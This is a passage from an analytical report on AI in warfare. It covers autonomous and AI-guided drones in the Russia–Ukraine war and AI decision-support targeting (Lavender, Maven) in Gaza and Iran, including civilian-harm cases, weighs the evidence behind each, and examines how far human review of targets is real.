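Some modules also find possible targets and mark them for the pilot. The Ukrainian company ZIR System told CSIS that its software recognises objects from a kilometre away, including infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks, artillery and tanks. In *«Знайшов – уразив»* ("Found it, hit it"), a Radio Svoboda report on Ukrainian forces' use of AI, Мартищенко quotes praise for such a system: "You may not even see this target", but the AI detects it from a kilometre away. A pilot who can't see the target can hardly check whether the software has identified it correctly.

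The drone becomes an autonomous weapon if nobody has to confirm the target. The operator sets an area and types of target, launches the drone, and leaves it to search and attack. ZIR System told CSIS that it was working towards this. Such a drone has mostly the same parts as one that needs a pilot to confirm the target, so removing that step is the small technical change Gubrud warned about.

| | Terminal guidance | Software marks targets for a pilot | Drone searches an area |
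| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who selects the target | The pilot | The pilot, often from the software's suggestions | The software |
| Last human decision | Locking on | Confirming a marked object | Launching the drone |
| What that person has seen | The target on video | A marked object, perhaps indistinctly | A map and earlier reconnaissance |

Descriptions from the front often blur these differences. Soldiers of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that they use Bumblebee drones from Swift Beat, a company owned by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), they said that AI helps the drone pick out a particular target, lock on and strike, and that the drone can work with or without a pilot. "Without a pilot" could refer to the last kilometre or the whole mission.

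### Hit rates, ranges and numbers

The most widely quoted hit rates come from CSIS, whose interviewees said autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. People from several military organisations and companies agreed on these figures, but they were giving estimates, and some of them sell the technology. The United States Army War College's War Room (2025) gives a higher starting rate of 30–50 percent, rising to around 80 percent.

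The two estimates may describe different pilots. In another passage, CSIS reports that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50 percent. If every attempt has the same chance of success, the average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by the hit rate:

| Estimate | Drones per hit without the software | Drones per hit with it | Improvement |
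| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS: 10–20% rising to 70–80% | 5 to 10 | 1.3 to 1.4 | 3.5 to 8 times |
| War Room: 30–50% rising to 80% | 2 to 3.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 to 2.7 times |

CSIS's summary that strikes become "three to four times more likely to succeed" therefore fits only the high end of its starting range, while its claim that units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine fits the low end. In either case, the software helps weak pilots most. CSIS also reports that soldiers can learn the autonomous functions in half an hour to a day, which is very useful to an army short of trained people.

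No published controlled comparison supports these estimates. It isn't clear whether the 70 to 80 percent counts every drone that took off or only those whose pilots achieved a lock, which would leave out drones lost on the way. "Success" may also mean a hit within a reasonable radius, not a destroyed vehicle. None of the figures measures how often a drone hit something its pilot did not intend, which matters more for human control than the number of drones saved.

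CSIS reports that the range at which software can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and up to two kilometres in good conditions. The manufacturer ZIR System claims that its drones can continue by themselves for up to three kilometres, hit a target to within about 90 centimetres and catch vehicles moving at 64 kilometres an hour.

Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones of all kinds it built that year. That figure is badly out of date, but no comparable public total seems to have replaced it. By October 2026, LB.ua described the Ukrainian and Russian armies as using AI drones with increasing autonomy. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the government-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, reports a success rate as high as 95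 percent for AI-assisted interceptor drones. Interceptors attack other drones, so their hit rate can't be compared with the rate for drones that attack vehicles and trenches.

Russia may have spread the simpler technology faster. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) cites reports of about 2,200 launches in September 2025 of the Molniya-2, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone. All mass-produced versions of the Molniya have basic AI functions. If those reports are right, Russia's launches that month equaled more than a fifth of the number of drones with such functions that Ukraine had set out to buy in 2024. The comparison is rough because it compares launches with planned purchases from the year before.

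### What Ukraine says and what it has written down

Ukrainian commanders want to take soldiers off the battlefield, but this does not necessarily take people out of decisions. In December 2024, near the village of Lyptsi, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. Operators controlled all the machines remotely. CSIS calls replacing front-line soldiers an existential necessity for Ukraine because Russia has far more people.

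Officials told CSIS that they wanted autonomy wherever it improved results, from gathering intelligence to the final approach, with a human in the loop only to decide whether to attack. CSIS expected this to shift later towards higher-level supervision, with people overseeing systems instead of approving each strike. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister for digital transformation, had gone further in January 2023, when he called fully autonomous attack drones a logical and inevitable next step.

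Drones that attack without human approval may come first in air defence. The Fourth Law ultimately plans to build sentry drones that watch the sky in front of a trench, take off by themselves when an enemy drone approaches, and ram it or explode beside it. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns another Ukrainian drone company, is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs a person only at the last step, though Small Wars Journal adds that this is "for now". Air defence is a good place to start because an FPV drone carries nobody and gives soldiers in a trench only seconds to react. Phalanx guns on warships already work in a similar way. The main dangers are to friendly aircraft and to people hit by falling wreckage.

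Ukraine has little written policy on autonomous weapons. In 2025 CSIS found no law or policy that defined "autonomy" or "autonomous weapons system", and Ukrainian sources often used "autonomous" for any unmanned machine. In August 2026 UNITED24 Media reported that the defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. The article also says that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons. Both statements could be true if the ban appears in operating instructions rather than in a broader doctrine.

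The report doesn't explain what counts as verification. A pilot whose link fails a kilometre from the target can't verify anything in the last half-minute, so the rule must either count a check at target lock as verification or exclude much of the terminal guidance Ukraine already uses. The report also doesn't explain how the ministry enforces the rule on units that work directly with manufacturers and often change their drones' software.

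Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that having a human in the loop is an illusion because operators are under pressure to defer to a fast and authoritative machine. This problem, known as automation bias, applies to software that suggests targets, especially ones the pilot can barely see. It applies much less to ordinary terminal guidance, because the pilot finds the target first and the software doesn't suggest one.

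Kokhanovskyy has described one case with no human check. In 2024, near Bakhmut, a Ukrainian team launched ten quadcopters in what it called "Terminator Mode", with instructions to destroy whatever they found in a certain area. The drones had no video feed or any other link. The team later flew other drones over the area and found that "a couple of soldiers, and one truck" had been hit, Kokhanovskyy said. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, the company has not repeated the trial.

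This is one man's account, given to *New Scientist* two years later, and his company sells drones. Inspecting the area afterwards couldn't show which drone had hit what, or whether another weapon had caused the damage. But the claim doesn't obviously help him, since it describes a weapon with almost no means of sparing a civilian or a soldier trying to surrender. If the account is accurate, the only human control was the choice of area and time. It's also unclear whether the ministry's ban existed in 2024.

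### Russian law and doctrine

Russia, like China, has published nothing comparable to the Pentagon's directive. Its public documents on AI are mostly about industry and state control. Its 2019 national strategy, updated in 2024, treats AI as important to economic growth and security. In November 2025 President Vladimir Putin insisted that the armed forces and security services use only Russian AI. In February 2026 he set up a presidential commission on AI, which includes the defence minister and the head of the FSB, the domestic security service.

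On 18 March 2026, the government published a draft law for public discussion. It would regulate civilian AI by level of risk from September 2027, but it explicitly exempts defence and security. An earlier draft policy called for a "human-centered approach", respect for human autonomy and a ban on harming people, but these principles would not bind the army if the exemption stays. Bondar describes the result as close supervision of civilian AI alongside "opaque, unconstrained military development".

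Russian diplomats in Geneva argue that international humanitarian law is sufficient for autonomous weapons, so governments don't need a new treaty. They accept that people should keep control of these weapons, but they want each government to decide how and don't think an operator has to control them directly. They also argue that machines could make fewer mistakes than soldiers who are tired, frightened or angry.

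Part of this argument is sound, because a prosecutor wouldn't need a new treaty to charge someone who sent a search-and-attack drone over a crowded town. Software might also be better than an exhausted pilot at telling a tank from a tractor, although Russia has published no test results showing this for its own drones.

The weak point of existing law is its reliance on governments to check themselves. Russia and Ukraine must both review new weapons as parties to Additional Protocol I, but outsiders can't see how either country reviews AI drones or how often they repeat the review after a software update. Russia's production methods add to the problem. Bondar reports that civilian engineers and volunteers first built the Molniya drone in garage workshops, and that the state paid for mass production after it had proved effective in combat. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said he was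 fully satisfied with this decentralised approach. It has given the army useful drones quickly, but a drone may be in combat before a lawyer or an independent tester has seen it.

In Geneva, Russia has also defined autonomous weapons as unmanned systems "other than ordnance" that work without any operator involvement. A drone that explodes on its target is arguably ordnance, so the definition may exclude the Russian weapon that comes closest to choosing its own targets.

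### Lancet, Molniya and V2U

The Lancet, a loitering munition made by ZALA Aero, works mostly with a human in the loop. A reconnaissance drone finds possible targets and sends video to a ground station. The crew selects a target and sends its coordinates and pictures to the munition. During the final approach, the operator can switch on an AI feature that one operator called "Ira", which "takes over and does the job".

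ZALA Aero has promoted its newer Lancets as able to recognise targets more accurately and hit their weak points. It also publicised a strike on a fast Ukrainian sea drone, but Ukrainian specialists who examined the footage told Bondar that the flight path looked more like the work of a person than of software. Another Russian manufacturer, Kronshtadt, has promoted swarms since 2021, including an aircraft that would manage up to ten smaller drones. Bondar found no public evidence that Russia had used such a swarm, and her Ukrainian military contacts couldn't confirm that it had. Ukrainian claims about Russian AI also need checking. Breaking Defense's *Inside Russia's plan to build autonomous drone swarms* traces reports of AI on Russia's long-range Shahed drones to Ukrainian military sources in December 2024.

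The first version of the Molniya cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for the Lancet. The Molniya's terminal guidance works much like Ukraine's. An operator locks on to a target, and the drone keeps following it if jamming cuts the link. As Bondar described it in April 2026, the software followed moving shapes that stood out from the background but did not recognise what they were. It relied entirely on the operator to tell a military truck from an ambulance.

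The V2U is the best-documented Russian candidate for an autonomous weapon. It carries a warhead of about three kilograms for 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin inside, a small commercial computer that can run image-recognition software. The drone reportedly uses YOLOv5, a widely available program for detecting objects in images. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected captured V2Us. He estimated that in May 2025 Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day and training the drone's AI in the process.

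V2Us that Ukrainian forces recovered in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile-phone networks, so an operator may have been able to guide them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other external link, so nobody could have corrected or stopped them after launch.

That proves there was no human on the loop during the flight, but not that the drone chose its target, since a missile that flies to fixed coordinates needs no radio link either. The recognition software and the drones' observed behaviour make it likely that the drones selected their own targets, and Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. A year earlier, she had held that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine, according to Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*.

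Bondar's most alarming example is weaker evidence of autonomy than the missing modems. In May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. Bondar interprets this as the drones choosing a target together, but V2Us recovered in the following two months still had modems, so a person might have redirected these seven. She also suggests that the drones recognise each other by their wing markings, but says she can't confirm it.

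### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) names them as Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. *The New York Times* investigated the strike, and LB.ua reports that an analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had selected its target by itself.

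This Molniya was more advanced than the type Bondar had described three months earlier. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that investigators found a Jetson Orin and object-recognition code that was unencrypted and still readable. Russia had apparently put hardware like the V2U's in a cheap drone that it launches in the thousands.

Investigators can learn from the code what kinds of objects the drone was able to recognise, but probably not which object it selected on that flight or with what level of confidence. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators had directed the aircraft beforehand, according to Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage. The drone was an autonomous weapon if the operators gave it an area to search, but closer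 to a semi-autonomous one if they had already picked a particular object.

CNN Brasil reports that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, and that fragments killed the three people. The software may therefore not have targeted them, or even the petrol station, and a piloted drone could also hit a wall. The case is the strongest public evidence so far of a civilian death from a weapon that selects targets, but the evidence comes from one side in the war and doesn't show that bad target selection caused the deaths.

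### Whether necessity is removing the human

McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will completely remove humans from targeting. Maksym Savanevskyi, communications director of The Fourth Law, which sells the technology, told LB.ua that its development could no longer be stopped. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but it may still be true.

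Jamming alone explains less of the move to autonomous targeting than such statements imply. Suppose a jammer protects everything within 300 metres and a pilot can lock on from one kilometre. The pilot can then choose the target while the link is good, and the software only has to guide the drone the rest of the way. Letting software select the target becomes tempting when the jammed zone extends beyond the pilot's lock-on distance, because the link then fails before anyone can see the target. Better cameras and tracking increase the lock-on distance and can therefore keep a person in the decision, but that person decides earlier, and more can change before impact.

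Armies can also control drones without radio. Both sides in this war fly some drones on a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect and which lets the pilot watch until impact. Bondar notes that the cable is heavy, leaves less room for explosives and shortens the flight. Commanders facing jamming can therefore accept these drawbacks to keep human control, or use software to reduce them.

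Ukraine has kept humans in control of some long-range attacks, but this takes extensive planning. Its drones cross a strip of jamming 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border and may follow more than 1,000 waypoints. They find their position by comparing camera images with stored satellite and terrain data. An operator of the Lyutyi, a drone that has hit Russian oil refineries, told CSIS that analysts prepare a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission. According to CSIS, the final approach remained mainly manual, even against a target more than 1,250 kilometres away. A refinery doesn't move, so the planners didn't need software that searches for targets.

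The shortage of soldiers is a stronger argument for removing human control than jamming is. Terminal guidance still needs a pilot to find each target, and a drone on a fibre-optic cable needs its own pilot for the whole flight. If Ukraine wants a few people to direct hundreds of drones, at some point they won't be able to look at every target, even if neither side is jamming.

The public record so far contains thousands of drones that finish an attack a human began and a handful of cases in which the drone probably chose its own target. There could be more such cases, because a drone without a link leaves little evidence beyond its wreckage, even for the army that launched it. Kokhanovskyy's team had to send other drones to find out what its ten had hit, and a commander who launches such weapons every day without a similar check won't know how often they attack the wrong thing.

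## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran: when a human approves what a machine proposes

In Gaza and Iran, the main controversy over AI has concerned software that proposes targets, not weapons that choose their own. Israeli and American forces used AI decision-support systems to find people or places to attack. Both militaries describe these systems as tools that help people decide, so officially a human was in the loop. The question in both wars is whether human approval amounts to human control. An Israeli officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each approval in Gaza. In Iran, American forces hit a primary school that their records still listed as a military facility, according to officials who spoke to the press.

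### From data to strike

Lavender, an Israeli program, looks for people, while the American Maven Smart System mostly looks for objects and places. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) describes the first and CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* the second. Their main steps are similar:

1. The system gathers data. Lavender drew on mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. In 2024, Maven drew on 179 data sources at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East.
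2. Engineers train the software on examples. For Lavender, these were data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. Image-recognition software like Maven's learns from collections of pictures.
3. The software scores or labels what it finds. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Maven draws a yellow box around a possible target in a satellite image or drone video.
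4. Officers decide which results to act on. With Lavender, they set the score above which a person became a potential target.
5. A person reviews the proposed target and approves or rejects it.
6. Software helps to plan the attack. Maven compares the available aircraft and other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the strike on the same screen and then watch its effects.

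Much of the human judgment comes in steps 2 and 4, before the approver sees a name or a yellow box. A source who had worked with Lavender's data scientists told +972 that the scientists used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Software trained that way is more likely to flag other civilians whose phone use looks similar. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said that on days with too few targets the army lowered the score it required. An approver who sees only the finished list may not know about either decision.

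### What six officers said about Lavender

The Israeli sister publications +972 and Local Call published the investigation in April 2024 and shared their sources' accounts with *The Guardian*, according to Fortune (2024). The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served during the war and used AI to generate targets. The magazine identified them only by letters or descriptions. It also obtained slides and footage of a 2023 lecture by the head of an army data science centre, which support part of the officers' account.

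The officers said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. An intelligence officer had to cross-check the evidence against each one and find out when he was at home. After Hamas led the attack of 7 October 2023, in which militants killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for such bombing. It didn't know who most of the junior members were, so it used Lavender to identify them.

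About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had flagged. They judged 90 percent of the identifications correct, and the army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the underlying intelligence. B. said he had "zero added value as a human" at this stage. He listened to check that the target's voice was male, because the army assumed any woman on the list was a mistake.

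Another program, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a flagged person entered his family home. The sources said that strikes sometimes hit a house after the target had left, because nobody checked again that he was there. They also said that software miscounted the civilians inside. B., one of the sources, described a common mistake in which a Hamas member had given his phone to a son or brother, and the army bombed that relative at home.

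These claims don't all have the same support:

| Claim | Who made it | The military's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants | Four officers | No such kill list exists |
| A check took about 20 seconds | B. | Analysts must examine each target independently |
| The army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Two officers | Commanders assess each target individually |
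| The army attacked junior militants only with unguided bombs | Three officers | The clear majority of munitions are precision-guided |

The military's last answer doesn't contradict the claim beside it, because an air force could use mostly guided bombs and still save the unguided ones for junior targets.

The sources also disagree about timing. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants ended after a week or two, mainly to save bombs. Yet the army reportedly approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and another source said it added tens of thousands of names to the tracking programs some weeks later. Readers therefore can't work out how many of the 37,000 people the army attacked, or how many strikes followed a 20-second check.

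Israel's Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings rather than people as targets. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* recounts an earlier +972 report, in which a former intelligence officer called the system "a mass assassination factory". An analyst can compare a proposed building with recent images, but a person's score, which may combine phone contacts, addresses and membership of a WhatsApp group, is harder to check.

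### What 90 percent accuracy would mean

If 10 percent of 37,000 identifications were wrong, Lavender flagged 3,700 people who did not belong to an armed group. A sample gives only an estimate of that rate. With a sample of 300 people, for example, the usual 95 percent margin of error would put it between about 6.6 and 13.4 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

Lowering the required score could change the result much more than sampling error could. In the following invented example, 30,000 of one million adults are militants.

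| | Higher required score | Lower required score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Militants flagged | 24,000 (80% of them) | 27,000 (90% of them) |
| Civilians flagged | 2,600 (0.27% of them) | 9,700 (1% of them) |
| Share of flagged people who are militants | 90% | 74% |

The lower threshold adds 3,000 militants and 7,100 civilians to the list. Because civilians far outnumber militants, even a small rise in the share of them the software flags adds many more civilians. An accuracy check at one threshold therefore doesn't hold for a lower one, and the army would need a new sample each time it changed the threshold.

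The civilians whom Lavender reportedly confused with militants included police officers, militants' relatives and men with the same name as a militant, so checking for a male voice would catch almost none of these errors. B. could refuse a target, but in 20 seconds he learned almost nothing that would give him a reason to. In this he resembles the person in Horowitz and Scharre's example who fires whenever a light bulb goes on.

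Even if everyone on the list were a militant, bombing a man at home could still kill his children, so the question of proportionality would remain. The officers said that the permitted number of civilian deaths was the same for all junior militants and that nobody weighed each man's importance against the harm to the people around him. If so, a general decision at headquarters replaced the judgment that the law requires for each attack, and even a careful approver could have made that judgment only by breaking the routine.

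### Israel's denial and its stated policy

The Israeli military (IDF) denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed lawful targets. The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) prints the full statement, which calls some of the claims "baseless in fact".

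The lecture that +972 obtained is hard to reconcile with part of this denial, because the system it described predicts whether someone is a militant. The speaker, "Col. Yoav", said the system learns the features of known militants and ranks other people by their similarity to them, and that it helped identify Hamas missile squad commanders in May 2021. But he also said that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions", which matches the IDF's description of the system as an aid to analysts.

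The IDF's statement is also the clearest public account of its policy for such software. Analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and IDF directives. Commanders must assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target, and choose a suitable weapon. In Geneva, Israeli diplomats have preferred the term "human judgment" to "human control", and have argued that existing law is enough without a new treaty.

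The statement mostly describes what the directives require, while the officers described what happened in their units, so both could be right about the rules, but they can't both be right about practice. Six officers from one investigation are too few to show how the whole army behaved, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, points out that nobody can fully test the claims unless the IDF gives access to its systems.

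Still, several of the officers were describing conduct of their own that reflects badly on them, and some defended it. One argued that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant, so the army has to accept the software's margin of error. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The evidence is good enough to believe that early in the war some units relied heavily on Lavender and made only cursory checks, but it is weaker for the exact numbers.

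### Maven and the opening of the Iran war

American forces had used Maven for years before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 after a month. CSIS says the first day's figure was ten times what was possible before Maven. Senior American officials said the military used the system to identify its most important targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

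Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had developed potential targets in Iran over several years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, so software need not have discovered 1,000 targets that day. Maven could help staff sort an old list, match weapons to targets and send out orders even if people had put every item on the list.

Accounts also differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Whether a "point of interest" is already a proposed target depends on how much work officers do before approving it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's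 Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab school strike.

Faster targeting also made targets run out sooner. By July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the list of Iranian targets was mostly exhausted. In Gaza, B. said, commanders who ran out of targets shouted for more, and the army lowered Lavender's threshold. There is no public evidence that American officers relaxed their standards this way. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

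### The school in Minab

A missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, around 10:45 on the first morning of the war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). O'Connor gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to KEYT, an American television station.

The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November. In March, an official told National Public Radio that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*). President Trump had blamed Iran, but the military refused to endorse that claim. Hegseth said only that the investigation was continuing and that the United States never targets civilians.

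Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. An official told KEYT that further delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Democratic senators wrote in a letter of 13 July from Senator Schiff's office (2026) that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school.

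Most public information about the causes of the Minab school strike comes from unnamed officials. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials familiar with the inquiry. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Walls and separate entrances later divided it from the base, and satellite images showed a playground and sports markings. Some analysts noticed the changes, but the main targeting database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

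Reports differ on why nobody corrected the record. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, as The Decoder recounts, an analyst flagged the change in 2019, but the systems did not communicate with each other and nobody involved in the strike saw the note. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officers ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", even though the target-development software contained such alerts. Both reports could be true, since officers might miss a specific note about the school and also dismiss a general warning that its file was out of date. Responsibility would differ, because a missed note is largely a failure of database design, while dismissing an alert is a choice someone makes.

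The role of AI is less certain. In March, officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that ordinary human error was a better explanation. By September, officials listed heavy reliance on AI and compressed timelines among several failures. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) overstates AI's role in its headline, since its own summary reports only that reliance on Palantir's software contributed. Palantir, which builds Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

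Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats had asked in March whether Maven identified the school as a target. The Pentagon has not answered publicly. The same article, which UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* reprints in Spanish, reports that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's lower accuracy doesn't explain the Minab strike, because software that recognised the building perfectly could still have passed on an old record that called it a military facility.

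Even an approver who read the file carefully would have had to check other sources, such as a recent image or the school's website, to discover the error. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told The Intercept (2026) that the first images and intelligence on a possible target are "just the start". He called the strike a failure of basic targeting standards.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence did not satisfy the rule on precautions. The block also contained Revolutionary Guard navy buildings, which were lawful targets according to Just Security, so planners had reason to look closely at where the base ended. If CNN's sources are right, officers knew they needed to check, which would make the argument for a breach much stronger.

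Fewer people were available to do that checking. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that the administration had cut staff who worked to reduce civilian harm, including at Central Command. ScheerPost's *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (2026) reports that in May the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had systematically failed to carry out its policy on civilian harm. Officials could have made these decisions about staffing and priorities without any AI, but the decisions matter more when software increases the number of targets that the remaining staff must check.

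### Minutes per target

Feldstein said that operators have very little time to review the intelligence and confirm that they are looking at a military target. The average is easy to calculate under stated assumptions:

minutes per review = people on duty × hours × 60 ÷ (targets × reviews per target)

The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers in the Iran war. A possible starting point is CSIS's account of exercises in 2023 and 2024. A targeting cell of about 20 people from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. The second row of the table takes its figure of 900 strikes in the first 12 hours from NDTV's *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours* and treats each strike as one target.

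| Assumption | Targets | Hours | People on duty | Reviews per target | Minutes per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One commander approves everything | 1,000 | 24 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| One commander, first half-day | 900 | 12 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 20 people work without a break | 1,000 | 24 | 20 | 1 | 29 |
| 20 people in two shifts, two checks per target | 1,000 | 24 | 10 | 2 | 7 |
| 2,000 people work without a break | 1,000 | 24 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,880 |

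These are upper limits for each case because they assume that reviewers do nothing else. Half an hour may be enough to confirm that a missile launcher is where yesterday's image showed it, but seven minutes is very little time to work out whether a building has changed use. The limits range from under a minute to two days, so we learn little from hearing that "a human approved it" unless an army also says how many people checked each target.

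The table would be misleading if planners had reviewed most targets before the war. At two hours per target, 20 analysts working eight hours a day could have reviewed 1,000 targets in 12.5 days. The school had existed for years, and Washington and its ally chose when to start the war, so the pace of the first day can't by itself explain why nobody caught the error. Review time during the fighting matters most for mobile targets and sites that officers add at the last minute.

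In Gaza, checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours. Checking each person for 15 minutes would take 9,250 hours, or 23 working days for 50 analysts. At two hours per person, the same team would need 185 working days. An army that wants to attack tens of thousands of individuals within weeks therefore has to hire many more analysts, check less or shorten the list.

A shortage of time may still not explain why the checks lasted 20 seconds. B. said he did "dozens" a day, and 60 would take 20 minutes. He surely had other work, but this suggests that the army had decided a longer check wasn't worth the effort.

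### Whether people question the software

Automation bias could make even a longer review less useful, since a person who trusts the software may spend the extra time looking for reasons to agree with it. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for this bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answer after receiving advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser sounded.

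The participants who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, self-confidence and how the adviser was described also made a difference. A short introductory course might therefore do harm if it makes officers familiar enough with a system to trust it but not enough to recognise its typical mistakes.

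The experiment can't show how often trained officers would approve a false target, because its participants were members of the public and nobody died if they were wrong. Officers are trained and legally responsible for their decisions, which should make them more careful. But they also get tired, have commanders who want more targets, and may see hundreds of correct recommendations before a wrong one. An army could measure the combined effect by secretly adding known false targets to the list in an exercise and counting how many its officers approve.

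The accounts from Gaza describe something like automation bias, but the army's instructions contributed to it. B. said officers checked more carefully at first and stopped once Lavender seemed to be right most of the time. The army had also told them they didn't need to look at the raw intelligence, so an officer who trusted the software was following instructions. Training individuals to be sceptical won't help much if their orders don't give them time to check.

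According to the defence analyst Peter Layton, whose work The Cove discusses, AI also favours what it can count and easier targets over harder ones, and it encourages people to act. Junior militants at home were easy to count and to target, since the army could link each one to an address automatically. An approver may check every name carefully and still never ask why these men are on the list.

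Minab may be an example of the opposite mistake, trusting the machine too little. If CNN's sources are right, the software flagged the intelligence as old, and people overrode the warning. Heeding it might have saved the school.

### The case that these tools can protect civilians

Supporters of AI targeting argue that better information should lead to fewer mistakes. Before Maven, analysts sometimes carried printouts between terminals that could not exchange data. Maven shows intelligence, friendly forces and information about civilians on one map. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. An exhausted or vengeful person may well make worse decisions than software, but people chose the examples that the software in Gaza learned from, and people under pressure lowered the threshold it used.

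The strongest argument for AI-assisted targeting is that it can give analysts more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's first director, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analysing it. Whether software improves their review depends on how commanders use the time it saves. Suppose each target takes 100 minutes, and software halves the 97 minutes spent on collection. If the number of targets stays the same, analysts can spend 51.5 minutes thinking about each one instead of 3. If commanders ask for almost twice as many targets, analysts still have only 3 minutes for each.

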